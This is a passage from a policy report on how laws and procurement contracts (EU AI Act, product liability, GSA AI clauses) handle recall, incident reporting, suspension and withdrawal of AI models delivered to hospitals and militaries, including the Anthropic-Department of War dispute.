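| Correction, recall, monitoring and suspension, for uses such as emergency triage and recruitment | December 2, 2027 |
| The same duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |
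| Compliance of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter that contains the incident-reporting duty. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until the later dates.

The rules could discourage updates to older systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A private hospital could therefore stay outside the rules indefinitely by keeping its old triage model instead of installing a significantly redesigned version.

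Under the Omnibus, if one company develops both the model and the triage system, the Commission's AI Office supervises that company, while a national authority supervises the hospital. The AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company carries out a corrective order, but someone at the hospital still has to turn the machine off.

### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

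Models such as Claude and Gemini also fall under separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply whether or not a particular use is high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office can first hold talks with the provider, and if the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding. Enforcement, including recalls, was due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

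A developer could comply with a recall of a hosted model within hours. For delivered copies, it would have to contact each customer, and for open weights, it would not know whom to contact. Article 93 of the EU AI Act gives the Commission power over the developer but not over everyone who has a copy. The Act defines recall only for AI systems, so it is unclear what a developer would have to achieve to recall a model.

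Developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. Under a more detailed voluntary code of practice, signatories watch press reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a way to report problems, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group. They report incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity, and send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved.

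This tracking does not depend on logs, so a developer can do it for delivered models too. But it works only if someone at the hospital recognises that the model caused a problem and reports it, or if the press finds out.

### The military exclusion

The AI Act does not apply to systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Omnibus left this exclusion unchanged. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* bases the exclusion partly on the EU treaties' provisions on national security and the role of public international law in defence.

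The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If an army used one system both to plan operations and to sort civilian patients, the Act could cover the medical use. The Act covers police work, although police forces need not give providers sensitive operational data. The exclusion's boundary is hard to draw because the police and an intelligence agency may both use the same system to track suspected terrorists. An article on Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, discusses this difficulty and the possibility that a court ruling could narrow the exclusion.

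The exclusion refers to AI systems but does not mention general-purpose models. A developer that sells the same model to hospitals and an army therefore probably still has duties concerning the model, but the army does not have to tell the developer about incidents.

### Does product liability reward giving up control?

Regulators can order a developer to correct a model, but an injured patient will want compensation. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof that they were careless, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Covington (2025), a law firm, expects more claims, partly because the directive covers psychological harm and property damage of any amount. Under the directive, a hospital's patients can claim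 for their losses, but the hospital cannot.

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, or that nobody could have discovered it given the scientific knowledge of the time. Both defences depend partly on whether the manufacturer still controls the product. According to IBF Solutions, a product-safety consultancy, a manufacturer in control loses the first defence if, for example, it fails to supply necessary safety updates. For the second, the relevant knowledge includes whatever emerges while the manufacturer has control. A manufacturer remains in control as long as it can provide updates, according to heise's *EU directive*.

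Suppose a developer delivers a triage model in January. In June, researchers discover that the model overlooks heart attacks when symptoms are written in a certain way, and in September it overlooks a patient's heart attack. If the developer could still supply updates in June, it can't claim that the defect was undiscoverable. If it had given up any ability to supply updates, it could ask the court to consider only what was known in January, so the directive gives developers some incentive to give up control.

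The reward is probably small in practice. A delivered model's weights do not change, so most faults in its behaviour were already there on delivery and the "arose later" defence would rarely help. A developer that can send a new version by courier probably also "can provide updates", even if it has no access to the hospital's network. To lose control in the directive's sense, the developer might have to stop offering that customer any new versions, and it would lose business as a result.

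The directive also gives the developer a good reason to supply fixes quickly. Its recitals treat an owner's failure to install a safety update as outside the manufacturer's control, so sending a fix strengthens the developer's defence. The hospital might then be liable under national negligence law for continuing to use the faulty version. Product Law Perspective (2026) notes that a contract cannot limit or exclude liability to the injured person, so the developer can't avoid that liability with a disclaimer in the licence.

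The Omnibus treats control similarly in its new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. What counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the developer distributed the system, including whether it released it as open source. A developer's duties can therefore shrink when it releases a model it can't take back, although requiring it to repair copies it can't find would be pointless.

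Lawmakers could instead make developers liable whether or not they kept control of their models. A model bill for US states by the Future of Life Institute (2026) would do this for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. Such a law would give developers a strong reason to keep a way to correct their models, or to refuse to deliver the most dangerous ones. But a developer might have to pay for a disaster that happened because a customer refused to install its fix.

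### US reporting laws and liability proposals

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Illinois legislators passed a frontier-model safety bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

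SB 53 would often not require a developer to report a fault in a delivered model. The 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so the developer has nothing to report if it never hears about the fault from its customer. The law also covers only a short list of incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, or harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so one patient's death from a model's bad advice would not normally qualify. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. SB 53 does not give California the power to order a recall.

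Federal regulators can act in their own fields. For example, the Food and Drug Administration can order the recall of a dangerous medical device, and software that diagnoses patients may count as one. But no regulator can order the recall of a general-purpose model on an agency's server.

Congress is considering broader rules, but none of them is law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would establish federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Such a rule, if applied to delivered models, would need to specify who pays when a customer is still running a version the developer has already corrected.

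### One fault at 12 closed sites

Suppose a model sometimes drops the word "not" when it summarises long documents. A hospital could give a patient a drug despite a warning in the records, and a military headquarters could misread an order. The developer hosts this version for most customers, but it is also installed at 12 closed sites: eight EU hospitals that bought it directly and four military bases that got it through a contractor. Each site needs 60 days to test a replacement. The figures are illustrative.

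| Day | What happens | Who is still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A hosted customer complains, and the developer confirms the fault in its logs | Everyone |
| 1 | The developer returns hosted customers to the previous version and warns the hospitals | The 12 sites, unless they stop using the model |
| 8 | The contractor passes the warning to the bases | The same |
| 14 | The developer finishes a corrected version | The same |
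| 21 | Couriers have delivered it to every site | The same |
| 81 | The sites finish testing and install it | Nobody |

For a site that keeps using the model,

days of exposure = days to make the fix + days to deliver it + days to test it = 14 + 7 + 60 = 81

Hosted customers are exposed for one day. These figures leave out the time before anyone noticed the fault, which could be much longer.

| What the sites do when they get the warning | Total exposure |
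|---|---|
| All 12 keep using the model | 12 × 81 = 972 site-days |
| The hospitals stop and the bases continue | (8 × 1) + (4 × 81) = 332 site-days |
| All 12 stop | (8 × 1) + (4 × 8) = 40 site-days |

The developer can't do much to shorten this by working faster. Halving the time needed to make the fix would save seven of the 81 days. A quick warning helps far more, provided the site acts on it. But a hospital that stops using the model on day 1 goes without it for 80 days, which could also harm patients if staff rely on it. Going back to the previous version would be better, if the hospital has kept a copy and that version doesn't have the same fault.

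If the model were part of a high-risk system and the postponed duties were in force, the hospitals would probably have to suspend its use. No such rule would apply to the bases, where commanders would weigh the danger against their need for the model. The delay could also be longer at the bases. If one security-cleared team had to test the new version at all four in turn, testing at the last would not finish until day 261.

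The timeline also assumes that a hosted customer noticed the fault first. If a base noticed it first and kept it secret, the developer would not know about the fault, and the hospitals and hosted customers would remain exposed too.

### Who checks a classified model?

People outside the US government might not learn of an incident with a model on its classified networks. Anthropic could not see the risk scores for Claude Gov's prompts, and the public knows about the scores only because the company sued over its exclusion. Inspectors general, courts and Congress can each find out more, but none of them is well placed to get a fault fixed quickly.

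The Department of War's inspector general can probably do the most. The office can demand records, interview staff and audit classified programmes. After an incident, its investigators could read the prompts and risk scores, check whether anyone had acted on them and ask technical experts to reproduce the fault. They can recommend that the Department stop using a model but can't order it to. The Secretary can block an inquiry that involves sensitive operational plans or intelligence, but must then give congressional committees his reasons. The office's independence is also limited because the president can dismiss the inspector general, as President Trump did in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others.

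Courts are less likely to help. Someone harmed by a secret system may never find out that a model was involved. In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. Even a plaintiff who knows what happened may be unable to get the evidence. In United States v. Reynolds (1953), three civilians had died in the crash of a military aircraft that was testing secret equipment. Their widows asked for the accident report, but the Supreme Court let the government withhold it. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the equipment.

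Other rules protect the government and its suppliers from paying damages. Under Feres v. United States (1950), soldiers generally can't sue the government for injuries that arise from their service. Boyle v. United Technologies (1988) protects a military contractor from claims over a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. It is unclear whether testing and approving a finished model counts as approving its specifications. The warning condition gives a developer a reason to tell the government about faults it finds in its hosted version of the model.

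Congress can question officials in closed hearings, require reports and withhold money. It has required reports on other secret operations. A 2017 law requires the Department to report each year on civilian casualties from its operations, in unclassified form with a classified annex if necessary. Congress could require a similar report on AI incidents, with the full details going to the committees and the inspector general. It could also make the Department describe the fault to the developer without disclosing the secret prompt that revealed it.

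Such a report would depend on officers recording incidents honestly and legislators reading what they receive. Hegseth's letters to congressional committees about Anthropic left out a legally required explanation, and a court acted on the omission because Anthropic sued.

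## What can a procurement contract require?

A contract can require a supplier to disclose any way it can interfere with a delivered model. It can also require the customer to keep logs, report faults and delete the weights when the contract ends. In 2026, though, US agencies and their suppliers argued mostly about which uses a supplier may forbid.

### "Any lawful use" and the 30-day deadline

The Department of War had told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to accept all lawful uses. Hegseth made this requirement general policy on January 9, 2026, in an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). He ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8. He also wrote that the Department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". OpenAI's February agreement, which allows "all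 lawful purposes", was an early example of such a contract.

This language removes the supplier's contractual bans, but the model may still refuse some requests because of its training. It also does not specify who decides what is lawful. The Department's lawyers would usually decide, unless the contract names someone else. A supplier could tie the phrase to the laws and policies in force when it signs, as OpenAI says it did.

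In the same strategy, Hegseth told the Department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion". He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning risks from models that don't reliably behave as people intend.

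An air-gapped site would struggle to meet that deadline. If delivery takes seven days and testing takes 60, a new version goes into use 37 days late. The site could run the full tests and still meet the deadline only if the supplier handed over the model 37 days before its public release. The deadline also gives the supplier more leverage, because withholding a single version can make the Department miss its own target.

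### Three versions of GSA's clause

GSA published its own draft AI clause on March 6, a week after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. According to Burr's law firm note, *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the draft was the most comprehensive attempt so far to define contractors' obligations to the government when they use AI.

Draft clause 552.239-7001 in GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gave the government an "irrevocable" licence to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose", but only for the duration of the contract. The clause also barred the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

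The draft clause banned refusals, which Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* describes as overriding suppliers' safety policies. The draft did not require a supplier to retrain its model or alter the weights, so a company hosting its own model could have complied by loosening its classifiers. The ban might have changed very little for a delivered model, whose refusals come mostly from the weights.

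GSA published a second draft, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), on June 17 and asked for comments by August 3. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the two drafts. GSA dropped the licence for any lawful purpose and the ban on refusals. The new licence covered only the work described in the contract and the product's commercially available features. A supplier could probably have kept a ban on surveillance under this wording, provided the agency had not ordered surveillance.

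The June draft also gave contractors some warning before one penalty, the cost of removing a system. If an agency terminated a contract over the "unbiased AI principles", the contractor had to pay that cost only if it had received written notice and failed to fix the problem. These principles stem from a 2025 executive order and require truthful and politically neutral answers. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) summarises the protection more broadly, as notice and a chance to cure before termination for cause.

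The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, pointed out in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the draft clause set no time limit for the fix. The Coalition wanted 30 or 60 days.

The Coalition's larger complaint was that many contractors sell a model they don't control. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells document analysis to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would be responsible for its AI provider's compliance, even though it gets the model under a click-through agreement that it can't negotiate. The Coalition suggested that GSA negotiate with the leading developers itself and publish a list of those that had accepted its terms.

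Open-weight models make this difficulty worse, because the developer may not know that a contractor is using its model. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called it unworkable to pass the clause's duties on to such developers. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

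GSA issued the final clause at the end of September. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers could use it immediately, before it took effect on October 19. GSA adopted it as a "class deviation", a departure from its normal regulations that lasts until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, says GSA planned to add it to its main programme of long-term supplier contracts on November 6.

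| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government may suspend use | Until the supplier fixes performance issues | Until the supplier fixes performance issues | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for removal costs after termination for cause | No cap | A cap chosen by the contracting officer | At most 25% of the affected order |
| Other companies with duties | Every AI service provider, through the contractor | Four types of company, each with its own clause | Subcontractors that handle government data |
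| Accuracy and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" | The contractor must "ensure" them | "Reasonable efforts" on accuracy and objectivity |

Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, does not say that the final clause restores the March licence or the ban on refusals. Some commenters still saw room for political pressure. Will reports that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought an official could use the accuracy requirement to "force the hand of a vendor", though less easily than before.

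The final clause may also not cover the developer of a delivered model. Under the definition described in Wiley's alert, a subcontractor is a firm that processes, transmits or handles government data. Anthropic can't see the prompts that users send to Claude Gov, so it might not count as a subcontractor on a similar GSA contract. The contractor would still have to tell the agency within seven days of any change that weakened the model's safeguards, but it would need its own agreement with the developer to learn of such a change.

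### M-25-22 and the EU's model clauses

Civilian agencies also follow M-25-22, a memorandum on buying AI that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It tells them to avoid depending on one supplier by negotiating for portable data and models, a transfer of knowledge and clear prices. Agencies must also be able to test and monitor what they buy, and suppliers may not train commercial models on non-public agency data without consent. Each agency decides the exact contract wording. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, so it would not have applied to Claude Gov.

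European public buyers can use a voluntary set of model contract clauses for buying AI, which a group supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. One version is for high-risk systems and a lighter one is for other AI. The high-risk version covers documentation, logs, human oversight, corrective action and the buyer's right to an audit. A hospital that signed it today would bind its supplier by contract to many of the duties that the AI Act postpones until December 2027. However, the clauses don't cover acceptance, intellectual property or liability, so the hospital would have to write its own terms on those.

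### Before the model goes into use

The sample clauses that follow are illustrations in plain English. They assume that the customer runs the model on its own machines.

Anthropic's evidence that it had no back door or off switch came in a sworn declaration, after the dispute had reached court. A customer can ask for the same statement before it signs:

> The supplier has listed every way anyone outside could reach, change or stop the model after delivery, including expiry dates, licence checks and built-in triggers. It knows of no others and will report any it discovers.

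Preparing the list takes the supplier some engineering time, mostly to check parts that other companies make. If the model runs in a secure enclave, for example, the list should include the chip maker's power to revoke a certificate. A supplier willing to hide a trigger would also be willing to sign a false statement, but that statement would at least give the customer a strong legal claim. Under the False Claims Act, the US government can recover triple damages from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment.

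Acceptance tests do not rely on the supplier's honesty:

> The customer may test each version with its own questions before using it, and may reject any version that gives more wrong answers or refusals than the contract allows.

GSA's March draft let the government run automated tests with its own questions and keep them secret. Secrecy stops a supplier from training the model to pass, but it makes a failure harder to fix. According to Pullin and colleagues, the June draft required the government to reveal its methods when it used the results to take action against a contractor for bias.

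The contract also needs a pass mark. If a model gives no dangerous answers to *n* randomly chosen questions, the customer can be about 95% confident that

rate of dangerous answers < 3/n

A hospital that wants a rate of dangerous answers below one in 1,000 therefore needs 3,000 questions without a dangerous answer. If a doctor takes two minutes to check each reply, that is 100 hours of work for every new version. The test can also reject a model that meets the requirement. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in 3,000 questions, a third of the hospital's limit, would fail about 63% of the time. A larger test that allows a few failures would be fairer to the supplier but would cost more.

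### New versions and the right to keep an old one

> The supplier delivers each new version for testing at least 30 days before it stops supporting the old one, and lists what has changed. The customer may keep the old version for 12 months after that, with safety warnings and fixes for serious faults.

GSA's March draft asked suppliers to make a reasonable effort to provide access to a new model alongside the old one for 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) suggests that private buyers combine notice, access to the new model and tests run by the buyer, as the final clause does. A customer that gets only notice knows when its model will disappear but not whether the replacement works.

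A customer with a delivered copy already has the old version on its machines, but it needs the contract to preserve its legal right to run that version and to require the supplier to keep fixing it. Providing those fixes is expensive. If new versions came every 12 weeks, the interval between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the supplier would be supporting about five at once. It would have to test fixes on each version separately, because a fix that works on one may not work on another. The supplier may reasonably charge more for this, or promise fixes only for serious faults.

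The right to refuse updates also lets a customer keep a dangerous version, such as Mythos 5, so the contract should state that recall notices override this right.

### Logs and incident reports

> The customer keeps prompts, replies and safety alerts for 12 months. After a serious incident, it gives the supplier the records needed to find the cause, with names and secrets removed, or lets approved staff read them on site.

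Both GSA drafts would have required contractors to keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days after a security incident. Anthropic took more than 90 days to find the January break-in in its own records, but a twelve-month retention period would have been long enough.

Storing a year of prompts and replies costs very little. At roughly four bytes a token, a year of replies from the 16-GPU system that Pan and colleagues studied would take up about 24 gigabytes. Even if the prompts were ten times as long as the replies, both would fit on an ordinary laptop. The main drawback is the risk of keeping a year of patients' details or military plans in one place, which the customer then has to protect.

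Agreed access is also weaker than the searches Anthropic ran on its own logs, because the customer chooses what to send and may remove the detail that caused the fault.

The supplier also can't ask for records of an incident it has never heard of:

> Each side tells the other within 24 hours of learning that the model has caused serious harm or has a fault that could cause it. A contractor between them passes the message on within another 24 hours.

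GSA's drafts required only the contractor to give notice. Under the March draft, a contractor had 72 hours to report an incident to the government and then had to send daily updates until it was resolved. The government could send feedback about the model but did not have to. The Coalition also objected that the June draft took its definition of "incident" from an information security law. A hospital's model could recommend a lethal dose without a security breach, so a contract should list harmful answers and unexpected actions separately from security breaches.

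A military customer may be unable to describe an incident within 24 hours, or at all. It could instead invent a prompt that triggers the same fault and send that to the supplier. The contract could also state that a supplier's questions about an incident are not an attempt to control operations. Michael's complaint about an Anthropic executive's questions shows why a supplier might want that in writing.

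### Recall deadlines and limits on suspension

Since the legal duties to recall a model are incomplete and exclude purely military systems, the contract has to set its own deadlines:

> Within 24 hours of a recall notice, the customer stops the affected use, returns to an earlier version, or records in writing why the use must continue. The supplier delivers a correction within 14 days or explains the delay and offers a temporary safeguard.

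To comply with the clause, the customer needs a fallback, which may mean keeping an earlier version loaded and training staff to work without the model. In an emergency, a commander can keep using the model by giving a written reason, which an inspector general can examine later. This exception makes the clause weak, because a customer can write a reason every time.

Suppliers might misuse recalls too. A supplier worried about being sued could issue a recall notice for every minor fault, and staff would soon ignore the notices. The contract could reserve recalls for faults that might cause death, serious injury or a major security failure. It could also make the supplier reduce its fee while the customer can't use the model.

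> The supplier may not stop the model, let a digital licence lapse or withhold a promised version because of a dispute. If the law or a government order requires the supplier to do any of these things, it must give the customer as much notice as the law or order allows.

A US agency gets most of its protection against a supplier revoking access from GSA's standard terms, but a hospital or foreign ministry has to negotiate it. A supplier that agrees to this protection gives up its quickest response to misuse. The supplier could ask for an exception for grave breaches, with an independent arbitrator deciding within a few days whether one has occurred. The customer would then know in advance who could order it to stop.

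This clause would not have protected a customer against the June 12 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because a contract can't override a government order. A hospital with a copy in an enclave could ask for a digital licence that would outlast a short suspension.

GSA's final clause lets the customer suspend use "at any time". An agency that pays by the token can therefore reduce the supplier's income from the contract to nothing without ending it. Suppliers may respond by asking for a minimum fee.

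### Transition, escrow and deletion

Some of the hardest terms concern the end of the contract.

> For 180 days after either side ends the contract, the customer may keep using the installed version at the old price. The supplier keeps fixing serious faults and helps the customer move to another model.

The Department allowed itself the same period to remove Claude. The customer can also make switching suppliers easier from the start. In his January strategy, Hegseth ordered programme managers to insist on modular systems, with enough documentation for another company to connect its product without the prime contractor's help. The June draft would also have required contractors to let agencies export their data in standard formats. The Coalition objected that contractors might have to pay for unusual exports themselves.

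Even if the customer exports everything, another model would not behave the same way. Staff often write instructions to suit how one model responds, and an adapter trained for one model generally won't work on another. The customer should keep the examples it used to train the adapter so it can use them to train the next model.

GSA's final clause limits how much a contractor must pay towards removing a system. If an agency terminates a $2 million order for cause, the contractor owes at most $500,000 and the agency pays the rest.

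None of this helps if the supplier has gone bankrupt. Software buyers sometimes deal with that risk through escrow, in which an independent company holds a copy of the program and releases it if certain events occur. A customer that can read its own copy of the weights doesn't need escrow to keep running the model. If the weights are locked in an enclave, it may need this:

A contract can require an independent agent to hold the decryption key and a version of the software that works without licence renewals. The agent releases both if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the model.

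The customer already has the encrypted weights, so the agent needs only the key and the software. This is safer than storing another readable copy of the model, although anyone who stole the key could unlock every copy that used it. The supplier can reduce this risk by giving each customer a different key. The agent should also test the deposit on suitable GPUs once a year to check that it works.

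According to Crowell, the June draft stated that contractors did not have to disclose model weights, so an agency that wanted escrow would have had to negotiate it separately. Even with escrow, the parties may disagree about whether the supplier has stopped its support, and a cautious escrow agent may wait for a court to decide. US bankruptcy law often lets a customer keep its rights under a software licence when a bankrupt supplier abandons the contract, but those rights help little without the key.

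The last clause protects the supplier:

> Within 30 days of the end of the transition period, the customer deletes the weights, including backups, compressed copies and adapted versions. A named official certifies this in writing. The customer may keep one sealed copy while an investigation is open.

GSA's March draft required certified deletion only from the contractor, which had to delete the government's data and any custom versions of the model. When the June draft included a similar term, the Coalition responded that automatic backups and legal duties to preserve evidence make immediate deletion impracticable. A hospital deleting a model would have some of the same problems, so the contract could let backups expire on their normal schedule as long as nobody uses them in the meantime.

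Under the March draft, the government would have owned a model that a contractor had fine-tuned for it, while the contractor kept ownership of the original. But the government's licence to use the AI system would have lasted only as long as the contract, so an agency could have ended up owning a fine-tuned model that it no longer had a clear right to run. The parties can avoid this by agreeing on a permanent licence for the fine-tuned model or on its deletion, and setting the price accordingly.

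A certificate can't prove that no copy remains, but it gives the supplier something to rely on in court if one turns up later.

### Two term sheets

The table applies these terms to a military base with an air-gapped network and to a hospital that runs a model in its own data centre. Both use a closed model with encrypted weights. The periods are suggestions.

| Term | Air-gapped defence site | Hospital |
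|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Any lawful use, with agreed exceptions and a named official who decides | Patient care and administration, with a list of forbidden uses |
| Remote access | None, with a signed list of any triggers or expiry dates | A maintenance connection that the hospital opens and records |
| Acceptance tests | Secret tests on the base; no use before approval | Tests on past cases with patients' names removed |
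| Updates | The base decides; support for old versions lasts 24 months | The hospital decides; support lasts 12 months |
| Logs | 12 months on the base; cleared supplier staff may read extracts there | 12 months at the hospital; the supplier gets extracts without names |
| Incident notice | Supplier within 24 hours; base within seven days, using an invented prompt if necessary | Both within 24 hours |
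| Recall | Stop, go back a version or have the commander sign for the risk within 24 hours | Stop the affected use or go back a version within 24 hours |
| Suspension by the supplier | Never during the contract | Only if an arbitrator finds a grave breach, and after 90 days |
| Transition | 12 months | 180 days |
| Escrow | The base holds the key permanently | An independent agent holds a spare key |
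| Deletion | The base destroys the drives and certifies it | The hospital certifies deletion, and an auditor may check |

The hospital and the military base differ most over outside access. The hospital can open a maintenance connection to get help quickly and close it afterwards. An enemy might exploit the same kind of connection to the base, and even the timing of a request for help could reveal something about an operation. The base therefore has to do more of its own testing and repair, with fewer people who understand the model.

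The base has longer periods because security reviews and courier deliveries delay each new version, and replacement software has to pass the same checks. A hospital could also need more than 180 days if it has built the model into its patient records system, so before signing it should find out how long a replacement would take.

Recall terms depend on who would bear the harm. A hospital's patients did not agree to the risks of a faulty model, and doctors can usually work without it for a while, though more slowly. A commander may face more danger from losing the model during an attack than from using it with a known fault. The decision to keep using it needs a signature because it may harm soldiers and civilians, and the supplier may never learn what happened.

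A supplier gives up far more in the defence contract. It can't suspend the model, withhold the key or check that the customer has deleted the model. It would rely on the agreed exceptions to "any lawful use" and on its freedom not to sign another contract. It might ask for a higher price, or refuse to deliver its most capable model on those terms.

The hospital offers the supplier more protection but has less bargaining power than a defence ministry. It may have to accept a standard contract with a few changes. In that case, it should probably press hardest for the ban on suspension during a dispute, prompt warning of faults and the right to keep a previous version. It can arrange many of the other protections itself, such as keeping logs and testing new versions. Several hospitals could also negotiate together and share the 100 hours of checking that each new version might need.

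## Should a developer be able to withdraw a model from a government?

A developer that objects to what a government does with its model might want the power to refuse to sell it the model or the next version, to forbid certain uses in the contract, or to disable a model the government is already running. Anthropic would not sell Claude without two contractual bans on its use, but it had no way to disable the model. Hegseth accused the company of seeking a "veto", which could mean any of these three powers, but a good argument against one can be a poor argument against another.

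### Who answers for military decisions?

The government's main argument goes roughly like this:

1. Decisions about the use of force belong to officials who answer to voters.
2. A supplier that can withdraw a model takes part of those decisions itself.
3. Suppliers do not answer to voters.
4. Suppliers should therefore not have this power.

In his February order, Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would determine the future of the armed forces. After the D.C. Circuit let the exclusion stand in April, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that "operational control" belongs to the president and the Department, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

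The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, filed the only brief supporting the government in that court. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, O'Neill (2026) argued that a company can't market itself as indispensable to the country's future and then decide when the country may use its technology to defend itself. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) criticised Judge Lin's August decision in favour of Anthropic. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a company embedding itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

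Almost everyone in the dispute agrees that officials should make military decisions. Amodei said so in his February 26 public statement, adding that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. In *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*, Irpan (2026) explains why he supported a brief by employees of OpenAI and Google. He favours limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but accepts that a government may reject terms that could take away its operational control, and may drop the contract.

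The claim that a supplier always takes part of the decision is more doubtful. A company that switched off a model during an attack would clearly do so. A ban in a contract is different because officials can read it before they buy. The Department used Claude Gov under both bans for almost a year and could have bought another model for the forbidden uses.

A developer that refuses to sell takes no decision away from a government that has other suppliers. In early 2026 the Department had few. Newsday reported that Anthropic had until recently been the only company of its kind approved for classified military networks. A refusal by the only supplier comes much closer to a veto. The government can avoid depending on one company by keeping a second supplier ready, which seems better than denying companies the right to refuse.

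### Can armed forces plan around an off switch?

AFPI's other argument is about reliability. Thayer says that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter a critical technology can create operational risk "even without an intent to sabotage". A software fault could trigger an off switch by accident. An enemy could steal the key the company uses to sign its commands, or blackmail an employee who has access to it.

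The risk that an enemy could trigger a shutdown is a strong argument against letting anyone outside the armed forces disable a running model. The argument doesn't apply to a contractual ban, which an enemy can't trigger.

Twenty-two former senior officials, including former service secretaries and the former CIA director Michael Hayden, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the California case. According to Newsday, they warned that "sudden uncertainty" about a technology embedded in many military platforms could disrupt planning and endanger soldiers. They were criticising Hegseth's order to remove Claude, but a sudden withdrawal by a developer would carry the same danger.

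Armed forces sometimes rely on tools that a supplier may withhold. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Ukraine kept using Starlink elsewhere because it had nothing as good. A force can plan for such a refusal if it has enough notice and a substitute. This argument supports long notice periods and backup systems, and is compatible with a supplier declining future work.

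A vague contractual ban can also make planning harder. Commanders can choose another tool if the contract plainly forbids a use, but they will find it much harder to prepare for a disagreement about the ban's meaning that begins during an operation. The D.C. Circuit's majority relied partly on a disagreement of that kind.

### A flaw that the developer finds first

A developer that also hosts its model may discover a dangerous flaw before a military customer does. That is a good reason for the developer to have a quick way to reach its customers, but a warning would usually be enough.

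Suppose Anthropic learned that Claude sometimes misread map coordinates. Disabling every copy would stop officers from using the model to choose targets, but it would also stop medics from using it to translate. The Department could end the first use and keep the second, because it knows how each copy is being used. A remote off switch would be better than a warning only if the warning failed to arrive or the Department ignored it. If the Department understood the warning and accepted the risk, a company that disabled the model anyway would be overruling a military decision.

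A developer's knowledge of its model's flaws is a better reason to forbid a use in advance, and Amodei relied largely on it to defend Anthropic's bans. In January 2026 he told Michael that the company was not second-guessing the Department's expertise in running operations, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. A ban imposed for this reason should end when models become reliable enough, so the two sides could agree on tests a model must pass for the ban to be lifted.

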